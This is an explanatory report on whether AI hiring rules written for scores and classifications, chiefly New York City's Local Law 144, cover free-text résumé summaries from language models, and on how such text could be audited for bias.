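# Whether regulating AI by its output format survives the move to free-text recommendations

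## What does it mean to regulate AI by the form of its output?

Employers, lenders and hospitals use software to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a course of treatment. Legislators in the United States and Europe have written rules for such software, and they have to define which systems each rule covers. One way is to cover only systems that produce a score, a ranking, a classification or something similar. This approach took shape when most software that assessed people produced outputs of this kind. Organisations now also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write a page about a person without giving any score or label. It is unclear whether rules written for scores still work when the output is prose.

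### Triggers and duties

A rule of this kind has a trigger, which is the test that brings a system under the rule, and a duty, which is what somebody must then do. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a trigger for regulating large AI developers but leave open how strict the requirements should be. Separating the two is useful because a law can fail in either part. Its trigger can miss the systems that worried the legislature, or its duty can be impossible to carry out on some of the systems it covers.

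A form trigger applies a duty when a system's output takes a listed form. For example, New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) requires audits of some hiring tools and covers a computational process that "issues simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation".

A use trigger imposes a duty based on the task an AI system is used for. The employment entry in the EU AI Act's *Annex III*, a list of high-risk uses, covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", and does not mention what those systems return. The European Commission reasons the same way in a worked example about an agency that refers jobseekers to employers. The agency's system falls under the entry because it evaluates candidates for recruitment.

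An influence trigger imposes a duty when an AI system's output affects a decision to a stated degree. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision". A consequential decision is roughly one about whether a person gets work, credit, housing, health care or a similar good, or on what terms. The bill's duties start in January 2027.

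One law can combine several triggers. The New York definition also requires that the output substantially assist or replace someone's discretion, which is an influence test, and that it do so in employment decisions, which is a use test. A tool has to meet all of these conditions, so the definition excludes any tool that fails the form test, however much influence it has.

### The case for form triggers

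Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derived requirements for legal definitions from European and American legal principles. Among other requirements, a definition should be precise and also practicable, meaning that people can easily tell from information they normally have whether a case falls under it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) similarly calls for each element of a definition to correspond to something observable or documentable, so that authorities can verify compliance objectively. The form of an output meets these standards well. An employer considering a screening product can open it and see whether a number appears beside each applicant's name, as can a regulator with a copy of the product.

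A tool's influence on a decision is harder to observe than the form of its output. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners working under the New York law, argues that "assisting" is a feature of how an organisation hires, not of the technical system. Two employers could use the same model from the same vendor and disagree about whether its output substantially assists their decisions. They would have far less room to disagree about whether it shows a score. When the city consulted on its rules, civil society groups frequently asked it to drop the "substantially assist" test because they expected employers to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it.

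A use trigger avoids this difficulty but can cover too much. Hiring involves a lot of software that nobody needs to audit, so a rule that covers everything used in hiring risks being what Schuett calls over-inclusive, meaning that it catches cases that need no regulation given the rule's purpose. A form trigger covers only tools that reduce a person to a compact judgement, which are plausibly the tools most likely to decide that person's chances.

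The rest of the case concerns the duty. The main duty under the New York law is a bias audit, a test by an independent auditor that compares how a tool treats groups defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and at its core this is simple arithmetic. If the tool selects or classifies applicants, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group that moves forward or receives a given classification. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor finds the median score for the whole sample and works out each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group above that median. Either rate then goes into the impact ratio:

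impact ratio = rate for the group ÷ rate for the group that fares best

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women advance. The selection rates are 48% and 47%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. In another of its examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of the 92 men and 44.7% of the 76 women score above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's ratio is 0.8. A lower ratio would break the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb by which US enforcement agencies generally treat such a gap as evidence of adverse impact.

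For these calculations, the auditor needs the tool's outputs and the applicants' demographic data, but does not need to know how the model works. Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratios. The method works only if every applicant's output lies on one scale or falls into one small set of classes. A pure form trigger covers only tools with outputs of this kind, so it would rarely require an audit that nobody could perform.

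A rule triggered by the form of an AI's output uses that form as a proxy for harm. Legislators care about unfair rejections, and they regulate scores because scores have tended to produce them. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not object to proxies, which the law uses all the time, but they show how one can become outdated. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, a rough proxy for the next generation of the most capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model could outperform many leading models at mathematics and coding, but it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. Training compute had become a less reliable proxy because capability now also came from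 computation done after training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote about the largest AI models and expressly excluded narrower systems, so their example proves nothing about hiring tools, but the same thing could happen to a list of output forms. One of Schuett's requirements for a definition is flexibility, meaning that it should contain only elements that are unlikely to change in the foreseeable future. The form in which software presents its assessment of a job applicant may not meet that requirement.

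### Predictive models and language models

The New York rule uses the vocabulary of statistics, which shows what kind of software its drafters had in mind. It defines the techniques it covers as ones that generate a prediction, "an expected outcome for an observation", or a classification, "an assignment of an observation to a group". The law was first proposed in February 2020, and the Department published its first draft of the rule in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Official definitions of AI from the period differ on which outputs they list. Among those that Schuett collected, the OECD's 2019 definition lists predictions, recommendations and decisions, while the European Commission's 2021 proposal adds "content".

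A predictive model for hiring typically learns from records of past applicants. Each record holds facts, such as years of experience and listed skills, and an outcome, such as whether the person got the job or stayed in it for two years. Training adjusts the weight on each fact until the model reproduces the known outcomes as well as it can. The model then applies those weights to a new applicant and returns a number, such as an estimated probability of 0.7, which a cut-off can turn into a category. The designers choose the type of output before training, and the model cannot return any other type.

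A language model splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probabilities are for tokens, and no step requires a number that represents the applicant's merit. The reply might describe one applicant as "a reasonable fit on paper" and another as "solid, if narrow", and nothing in the system determines which of the two is the better assessment.

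A language model can also produce a score, if its instructions call for one. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini both to score and to write. The model rated, from 0 to 10, how closely job postings matched the most recent role on a résumé, and in a separate step it wrote four-sentence summaries of applicants, with three sentences of fact and a fourth on how the person's experience suited the job. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) describes a method that applies fixed rules to automated assessments of interview answers to produce the label "advance", "do not advance" or "defer". The form of a predictive model's output is part of its design, but the form of a language model's output depends largely on its instructions, so a vendor may be able to turn a scoring product into a writing product by editing a few lines of them.

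Hiring software has been moving in this direction. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, review 40 representative works and describe a shift from systems that only match or rank candidates to systems that work in several stages, gathering evidence, comparing people, and then taking the next step or helping a recruiter take it. They also argue that measurement has not kept up with this shift. For instance, a ranking metric tests the order of a list but not whether the evidence behind it is true. The 40 works are not a statistical sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how many employers have made the change.

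### One applicant, four outputs

A hypothetical case makes the difference easier to follow. A woman applies for a job in a payroll department. She has eleven years of relevant experience and a gap of fourteen months between her last two employers. The employer's software could process her file in any of four ways:

- **Score:** 62 out of 100.
- **Label:** "do not interview".
- **Summary:** two paragraphs that mention her experience in a sentence, dwell on the career gap, and make no recommendation.
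- **Drafted rationale:** a short statement, ready for the employer's records, that gives reasons for rejecting her.

All four could lead to the same rejection. The recruiter may be interviewing only people who score above 70, or may follow the label without opening the file. The summary gives no advice, and every sentence in it may be true, but a recruiter with eighty files to get through could easily come away remembering little except the gap. If the rationale arrives before anyone has made up their mind, signing it is the least effort. (A model can also draft a rationale after the decision. It can then no longer cause the rejection, though it may become the official account of it.)

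The applicant receives the same letter in each case and probably cannot tell which output lay behind it, but an auditor would notice the difference at once. The auditor can use the score and the label directly in the calculations above, comparing the score with the median and counting the label as a selection or a refusal. The summary and the rationale are paragraphs of text, and somebody would have to turn them into something countable before the auditor could do those calculations.

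### Coverage, performance and effect

Prose of this sort, with no required score or label, is free-text output, and it raises three questions that are easy to run together.

One question is whether the law covers a free-text recommendation. Answering it requires reading statutes and rules, and the answer can differ between New York, Colorado and the European Union even when an AI system writes the same two paragraphs about the same applicant.

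Another question is whether anyone can carry out the duty when the tool's output is text, which depends on the duty as much as on the text. An employer can tell applicants that it uses an automated tool whether the tool writes numbers or sentences, but it can calculate a selection rate only if there are selections to count. This is a question more for statisticians and auditors than for lawyers.

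The remaining question is whether text affects decisions enough to matter. Answering it requires experiments on recruiters, loan officers and doctors, because reading a statute or inspecting a product can't reveal how they act on what they read.

Each of these questions has to be answered separately. Even if an experiment showed that recruiters follow written summaries closely, a court would still have to decide what "simplified output" means. The payroll applicant's summary might keep her from getting an interview without being covered by the law, which would be a significant gap. If the law does cover the summary but the auditor has nothing to count, the employer owes an audit that nobody knows how to produce. Neither problem would do applicants much harm if recruiters only skim such summaries and decide on other grounds.

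## Does a written assessment of a job applicant fall under New York City's hiring law?

Whether Local Law 144 covers a written assessment depends on what the text contains and how heavily the employer relies on it. Text that advises for or against an interview probably meets the law's output test. The city's guidance doesn't settle whether a summary without advice also meets it. Even an assessment that meets the test can fall outside the law, as a plain score can, if the employer gives it too little weight.

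New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use a covered tool only if its bias audit is no more than a year old and a summary of the results is public. The employer must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and name the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

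Local Law 144 allows employers to use a tool that does poorly in its audit, but other statutes make them liable for any discrimination. Those statutes apply to a biased summary whether or not Local Law 144 covers it, but an applicant would have to find out that the summary existed before bringing a claim.

### What counts as simplified output

The Council did not define "simplified output". It followed the term with "including a score, classification, or recommendation", and "including" normally introduces examples rather than a complete list. On that wording alone, a summary could easily qualify, since two paragraphs about a ten-page application are a simplified version of it.

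The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed the phrase in its 2023 rule. There, simplified output "means a prediction or classification", and the rule lists forms that either may take, with examples:

- **Score:** a rating of a candidate's estimated technical skills.
- **Tag or categorisation:** sorting a résumé by key words, or "assigning a skill or trait to a candidate".
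- **Recommendation:** whether a candidate should get an interview.
- **Ranking:** ordering candidates by how well their cover letters match the job description.

The rule excludes the output of tools that "translate or transcribe existing text", such as software that converts a résumé from a PDF or types up a recorded interview.

The rule's example of a recommendation describes its content but doesn't specify a format. A model's advice on whether to interview someone can be a label or the last line of a long memo. Suppose a memo on the payroll applicant ends, "Given the recent gap, I would not put her forward for interview." That is a recommendation. It also fits the rule's definition of a classification, because it places her in the group of people not to interview. An employer would struggle to explain why this advice counts when given as a label but not as a sentence.

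It is harder to tell whether the law covers vaguer advice, such as "Worth a call if the stronger candidates drop out." This advice is about whether to interview her, but it does not clearly assign her to either group.

The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion. If a model writes profiles of people in a résumé bank so that a recruiter can decide whom to approach, those profiles fall outside the law whatever they contain.

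### Two readings of a summary

Neither the rule's examples nor its exclusion clearly covers a summary with no recommendation. The exclusion does not obviously apply because a summary, unlike a transcript, keeps only what the model selects. But a summary is not expressly a prediction either.

Read broadly, the rule covers many summaries. It gives "an assessment of a candidate's fit" as an example of a prediction. Neither that phrase nor "assigning a skill or trait" requires a number. A summary that calls the applicant "a careful bookkeeper" assigns her a trait, and one that describes her experience as well suited to the role assesses her fit. The summaries that Nghiem and colleagues generated close with a sentence on the applicant's suitability, which would be enough for the rule to cover them.

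The Department's explanations also suggest that a written assessment could be covered. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides for auditors, describes techniques that generate a prediction "such as scores, rank, categorization or assessment". The Department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that a prediction "includes but is not limited to" an assessment of fit or likelihood of success. The FAQ's short definition of a covered tool omits the words "simplified output".

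The drafting history also supports the broad reading a little. The September 2022 draft covered only techniques whose inputs and parameters had been refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data. The Department dropped that condition from the final rule, explaining that it had changed the definition to expand its scope. It also considered software that produces text, and exempted translation and transcription without mentioning summaries.

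The narrow reading starts from the word "means", and holds that an output must be a prediction or a classification before its form matters. The rule defines both in statistical terms. A statement that someone left one job in March and started another fourteen months later is neither. The exemption for transcripts doesn't imply that all other text is covered, since the Department may have included it only to reassure people. The slides' examples all involve résumé-screening software that selects, scores or removes applicants, and neither the slides nor the answers mention summaries or generated text.

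A vendor could push the narrow reading further by pointing to the rule's requirement that a computer at least partly identify the inputs and their relative importance "in order to improve the accuracy of the prediction or classification". Developers train a language model first of all to predict tokens, not job performance, so the vendor could argue that its training never improved a prediction about applicants. But this argument would also exempt a language model that returns "62 out of 100" or "do not interview". The Department is unlikely to accept that such an output is not a score or classification just because a language model produced it.

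The broad reading is more convincing for summaries that evaluate the applicant, and the narrow reading for summaries that only report facts. The payroll applicant's summary only reports facts. Its emphasis on the career gap works against her, but an inspector could not identify any sentence as an assessment. A vendor could therefore make a product more likely to be exempt by instructing the model to leave out evaluative phrases, even though the summaries would keep the same slant.

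The notice duty would be awkward to apply to such a summary even if the law did cover it. An employer can list the characteristics that a scoring tool assesses. If it uses a language model instead, it can list what it told the model to look for, but the summary may include something that isn't on the list, such as a career gap.

### How much the employer relies on the output

A tool that passes the output test must also "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The rule gives this phrase three alternative meanings, and the Department's slides illustrate each of them:

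- **Sole factor:** the employer relies on the simplified output and considers nothing else. In the slides, screening software determines who gets an in-person interview.
- **Heaviest factor:** the employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other. In the slides, both software and people score applicants, and the software's scores count for more.
- **Overruling:** the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. In the slides, people choose ten applicants to interview and software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

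This test can exempt a plain score. Suppose an employer gives 40% of the weight to the tool's score, 40% to a recruiter's reading of the résumé and 20% to a skills test. The score does not outweigh the recruiter's reading, so the law requires no audit unless the employer also uses the score to overrule someone. If the score's share rises to 41% and the recruiter's falls to 39%, the law applies. The employer sets these weights, and applicants never see them.

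The September 2022 draft of this test covered using an output to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, but the final rule covers only overruling. The Department said it revised the definition in December 2022 "to ensure greater focus", and the only substantive change was the removal of "or modify". The deleted words would have suited written assessments well, because a paragraph about a career gap is more likely to make a recruiter slightly less keen on an applicant than to reverse a decision the recruiter has already made.

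With both tests in place, the four outputs for the payroll applicant come out like this:

| Output | Is it simplified output? | When does the reliance test bring it under the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 62 | Yes | When the recruiter interviews only people above 70, but not when the score merely equals another criterion in weight |
| "Do not interview" | Yes | When the recruiter follows the label without opening the file |
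| Summary with no recommendation | Uncertain, and doubtful if it only reports facts | Perhaps when the recruiter reads nothing else |
| Drafted rationale for rejection | Probably, if the model writes it before the decision | When the recruiter signs it without considering anything else, but not when the model writes it after the decision |

The two entries for prose are less certain than the other two because the reliance test assumes that people can separate the tool's output from everything else they considered. They can do that when the output is a score. A recruiter who reads only a written summary has, in one sense, relied solely on the tool. But the employer could reply that the recruiter weighed facts about the applicant, such as her experience and her career gap, and just read about them in the summary. The "heaviest factor" branch helps little, because nobody gives a paragraph a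 percentage weight. The overruling branch applies only if the recruiter had already reached a conclusion, and a recruiter who starts with the summary has not.

### What employers have said and published

In the law's first months, employers' reasons for not producing audits concerned how much they relied on their tools. In *NYC AI Audit Law* (September 2023), Fleischer-Black interviewed lawyers and an auditor about why so few audits had appeared. The auditor, Paul White, said that several clients had put their audits aside after the final rule came out because they believed enough human judgement went into their decisions. James Sherer, a lawyer, had heard from organisations that considered their tools "not sufficiently determinative". Other companies had discussed not using their AI tools for New York jobs at all.

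Some of these claims may be right, but they can be hard to reconcile with how recruiters work. Another lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, pointed out that recruiters often don't read all the lowest-ranked applications. K.C. Halm suggested that if a tool leaves 30 résumés for people to review, the employer has arguably relied on the tool alone to discard the rest.

None of the people Fleischer-Black quoted argued that a tool was exempt because it wrote prose. The five published audits in the article covered three tools that sorted applicants into two groups and two that scored them. The article appeared less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it is weak evidence of how employers classify written assessments now.

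The best-known attempt to measure compliance took place a few weeks later. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers. They drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, made up largely of firms that hired recent Cornell graduates. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked the students' findings, then emailed the employers and obtained two more audits.

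They found 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice to applicants, including 11 with both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 had a notice.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer owed one. Only some of the possible explanations would be violations. The employer may have no such tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may be waiting for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. It may have sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents somewhere hard to find.

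Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The published counts do not separate firms that had no tool from firms that had one they considered exempt. One of the other three used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

The evidence that employers publish selectively is somewhat better. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, but *Auditing Work* reports that, according to people in the audit industry, many tools on the market fall below that level. Some of them said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. One reason may be that a published ratio can help a plaintiff in a discrimination case, while fines under Local Law 144 reach at most $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation. The 18 published audits are also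 a small sample, and Gerchick and colleagues later studied 116.

Wright and colleagues mention résumé summaries among the services that vendors sell to hiring managers, but they did not record what kind of output each employer's tool produced, so their study cannot show whether employers treat text as exempt. It does weaken the argument that the form of an output is easy to check, because applicants and outside researchers cannot access the product. An employer that decides its summaries are not simplified output does not have to tell anyone, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from an employer that has no tool.

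### What the city has enforced

The Department could inspect the product, but it has seldom investigated. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the Department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the Department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

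The Department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and publication.

The gap between one and 17 reflects badly on the Department's reviews, but it doesn't show how many employers wrongly consider themselves exempt. All 32 companies had published audits, and the dispute was over the quality of those audits. An employer that had decided the law didn't cover its written summaries would not have been on the list.

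Accounts differ on whether the Department may proactively seek out such employers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the Department rarely uses it. The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited.

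The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it agreed to interview employers, watch demonstrations of their tools and review system documentation, all obvious ways to learn that a product writes paragraphs. The payroll applicant is unlikely to complain about a summary she has never seen, but the agency declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about.

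### Changes in 2026

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's 2023 wording was still in place in the summer of 2026. In July, the Department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, on the city's rules site, showed the rule that took effect on July 5, 2023 and no later amendment. In August, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the Department's main page on the law, still offered only the rule, answers and slides from 2023.

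The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, and it gives "automated employment decision tool" the same meaning as in the 2021 law. This is only slight evidence that the City Council is content with the definition, because a law that commissions a study is not an obvious place to rewrite it. The city's researchers will face the same uncertainty about summaries when they decide which tools to include.

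On October 5, 2026, the Council held a hearing on a larger set of AI bills. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, written testimony for the US Chamber of Commerce, Tomkowitz (2026) objected to most of them, including bills on chatbots, incident reports and whistleblower rewards. Tomkowitz does not describe any of the bills as an amendment to Local Law 144.

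One of them, Introduction 2602, could still matter for hiring. It would require a third party to validate AI systems before anyone markets, sells or deploys them, and Tomkowitz complains that it does not adequately separate high-risk systems from low-risk ones. If that description is accurate, the bill could cover a résumé summariser without anyone having to decide whether a summary is a prediction. It could also cover a great deal of harmless software, as usually happens when a law drops a test of form without adding a narrow test of use.

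After the hearing, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the Department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, has emphasized enforcing existing laws. The Department's interpretation of "prediction" therefore matters for written assessments. The Department could remove much of the doubt by adding a résumé summary to its rule as an example of either what counts as a prediction or what does not.

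## How can text be audited for bias?

If the Department listed résumé summaries as a kind of prediction, employers would need to have them audited for bias, but auditors could not do this by following the current rule. The rule's calculations require a selection, class or score for every applicant, and a summary may contain none of these. Researchers have other ways to test text for bias, but each measures something different, so a tool can look fair on one test and unfair on another.

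### What the impact ratio needs

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate or scoring rate (the share of the group above the sample's median score) divided by the rate of the group that fares best. A ratio below 0.8 breaks the four-fifths rule. Neither rate is meaningful for a set of summaries. Every applicant gets a summary, so if the auditor counts that as being selected, every group's rate is 100% and every ratio is 1, whatever the summaries contain. The scoring rate requires a median, so the auditor would have to put the summaries in some order. Sorting them by length, for instance, would produce a ratio that compares the groups only on the length of their summaries.

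To get a meaningful ratio, someone has to choose a procedure that turns each text into a yes, a no or a number. The ratio then depends on that procedure as well as on the tool, so two auditors with the same texts could get different ratios without either making a mistake.

The federal basis of the four-fifths rule is also in doubt. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that those guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment discrimination law. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces much of that law, expected to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027. EEOC (2026) has also proposed ending the EEO-1 report, the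 source of the race, ethnicity and sex categories in the New York rule.

The city's formula does not depend on the guidelines, although the city might have to specify the categories itself. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers will also remain liable for disparate impact, the disproportionate harm that a neutral-looking policy does to a protected group.

### How well the ratio works for scores

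A text audit doesn't have to be perfect to compare well with the audits employers publish now. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of these audits from 44 reports published between July 2023 and November 2024. Of the 116, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In 83%, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several audits had more applicants with missing data than with complete data.

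They worked out how much the missing data could matter by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. In their example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If those 50 were all women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%. If they were all women and all advanced, it would be 90 ÷ 150, or 60%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's 50% could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

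By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Their other main criticism is that the calculations do not match how employers use the tools. They call the median an "unrealistic" cut-off, because employers set their own thresholds. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of scorers could have equal scoring rates across groups but very unequal interview rates. The rule also lets an auditor pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes little or none of its own hiring. When there is too little historical data, the auditor may use test data, which in at least one case consisted of scores from a random number generator.

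### Making the model give a verdict

The simplest workaround is to make the model produce an answer the formula can use. The auditor gives the model each application, asks for a yes or no (or a score) as well as the summary, sorts the answers by group and calculates the ratio as usual.

Much of the early research on language models in hiring relied on verdicts of this kind. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes JobFair, a 2024 benchmark that tested for gender bias with real anonymised résumés, and a separate proposal to audit models with correspondence experiments, in which otherwise equal applications signal different races or genders. The correspondence work found that models modestly favoured women. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), Seshadri, Chen and colleagues object that several audits from this period reduced the task to yes-or-no decisions or salary figures,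 which is not how employers use the models.

The method scales well. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models on about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. For each posting they created four pairs of fictitious candidates, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. This gave 24,024 pairs per model. The prompt required a "yes" or "no" on whether to give the candidate a phone screen, with no explanation.

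GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave only the White-named candidate a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate a yes in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap.

The same gap produces a lower impact ratio when fewer people are selected. A gap of 2.12 points gives a ratio of 0.96 if half of the White-named candidates get a yes, but 0.79 if only a tenth do. An average gap can also understate how often a model treats the two candidates in a pair differently. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the 3.01-point gap, gave them different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but many of those differences cancelled out.

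For an auditor of summaries, the bigger problem is that the recruiter never sees the verdict. The prompt that Gao and colleagues used suppresses the kind of text a recruiter would read. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, likewise had models return a recommendation from 1 to 10 in a fixed format, to minimise free-form variation. That is sensible for comparing scores, but it removes what a text audit needs to examine.

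An audit's result can also depend on whether the model has to explain its answer. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés from a Singapore setting, with and without a request for reasons, and found that asking for an explanation may amplify bias. An audit that asks only for a yes or no might therefore make a product that writes paragraphs look fairer than it is.

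A score that a model is forced to give may not reflect a judgment. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), researchers pressed models to rate a patient's pain from a transcript that contained no information about it, and some models confidently invented a score. The invented scores did not differ significantly between White and Black personas in any of the four models with adequate samples, although those samples had only 18 to 46 items each. Even a larger study with the same result would provide little evidence of whether those models' writing is biased when they have relevant information.

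More refined methods also need a score. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method that audits one decision at a time. It resets the features linked to a protected group, scores the candidate again and subtracts the second score from the first. It flags the decision if the change moves the candidate across the cut-off. This doesn't work with prose alone, because there are no scores to subtract or compare with a cut-off.

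### Changing the name and comparing the texts

An auditor can test a model's prose for bias by changing only a signal of group membership. The auditor adds a name typical of one group to a nameless résumé, has the model summarise it, then does the same with a name typical of another group. If the summaries differ systematically across many résumés, the name must have caused the difference. Because the auditor assigns the names, this test doesn't need the demographic data whose absence undermines the New York audits.

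Seshadri and colleagues tested six models for bias in résumé summaries, using 525 synthetic résumés and 1,175 from a public dataset. They used 100 first names for each of four groups (Black and White women and men), all with the surname Williams. For some of the synthetic résumés, they added awards, clubs and volunteering that fitted the group. The models wrote summaries of 100 or 200 words, in the first or third person and at two randomness settings, five times each.

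To compare the texts, they used automated measures of five properties:

- **Reading ease:** a formula based on the length of sentences and words.
- **Reading time:** a figure proportional to the number of characters.
- **Polarity:** how positive or negative the wording is.
- **Subjectivity:** how much of the text is opinion.
- **Regard:** whether the text presents the person's group favourably.

For each measure and combination of settings, the researchers tested whether the average difference between paired summaries was zero. Up to 20% of these tests found a significant difference when race was changed, and up to 3% when gender was changed. On the synthetic résumés, the model Mixtral 8x7B averaged about 17% for race, while Command-R showed no racial differences.

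These percentages are shares of statistical tests. Each test covers a whole set of résumés and counts a difference in either direction, so the percentages do not measure how many candidates fared worse. The paper's discussion is therefore wrong to describe a worst case in which 20% of the remaining candidates come across less favourably. The added activities also make the results harder to interpret, because a summary should change when the résumé does.

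Seshadri and colleagues also checked whether their measures detect differences that matter to recruiters. Six human resources professionals judged 200 pairs of summaries that deliberately differed, for example in whether they gave numbers for the candidate's achievements. Four of the six preferred summaries with numbers, one preferred summaries without them, and all five measures detected the differences. This is reassuring, but the professionals were choosing the better of two summaries of the same candidate and were not asked whom they would interview.

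Nghiem and colleagues' study of four-sentence summaries was much larger. They gave each résumé eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and generated nearly a million summaries with four models. They ran each version twice to compare the effect of changing the name with the models' ordinary randomness.

The three factual sentences varied little, and average sentiment differed between groups by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The fourth sentence, which evaluates the applicant, did vary, mostly in a minority of extreme cases. In one, a model credited an applicant for a chief executive's job with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but listed "staff management" among the strengths under a Black man's. Many recruiters might not notice the difference, but a classifier rated the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90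 for agency, meaning how far a sentence presents the person as acting on their own initiative.

To see whether such differences matter, Nghiem and colleagues had two language models rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. They then calculated a flip rate, which is the share of name pairs in which one version passes a cut-off and the other fails. If three of the eight versions pass, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are split, so the flip rate is 54%. With a cut-off of 6 and summaries written by Google's Gemma, the average flip rates were:

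| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Evaluative sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumés, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When they read only the evaluative sentence, that pattern largely disappeared, but individual scores depended more on the applicant's name. An impact ratio would probably be close to 1 in that case, because changing the name turns some passes into failures and some failures into passes. An applicant who failed but would have passed under another name still has reason to complain.

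The result for full summaries is the most relevant, since recruiters would normally see all four sentences, and it is less alarming. One judge produced a lower flip rate for summaries than for résumés, and the other produced a higher one. Randomness also accounts for much of the instability. Of the cases in which a new name produced an unusually large change in the evaluative sentence, between 72% and 88% also changed that much when the model ran twice with the same name. An auditor could therefore find most of the fragile cases without demographic data by running each résumé twice.

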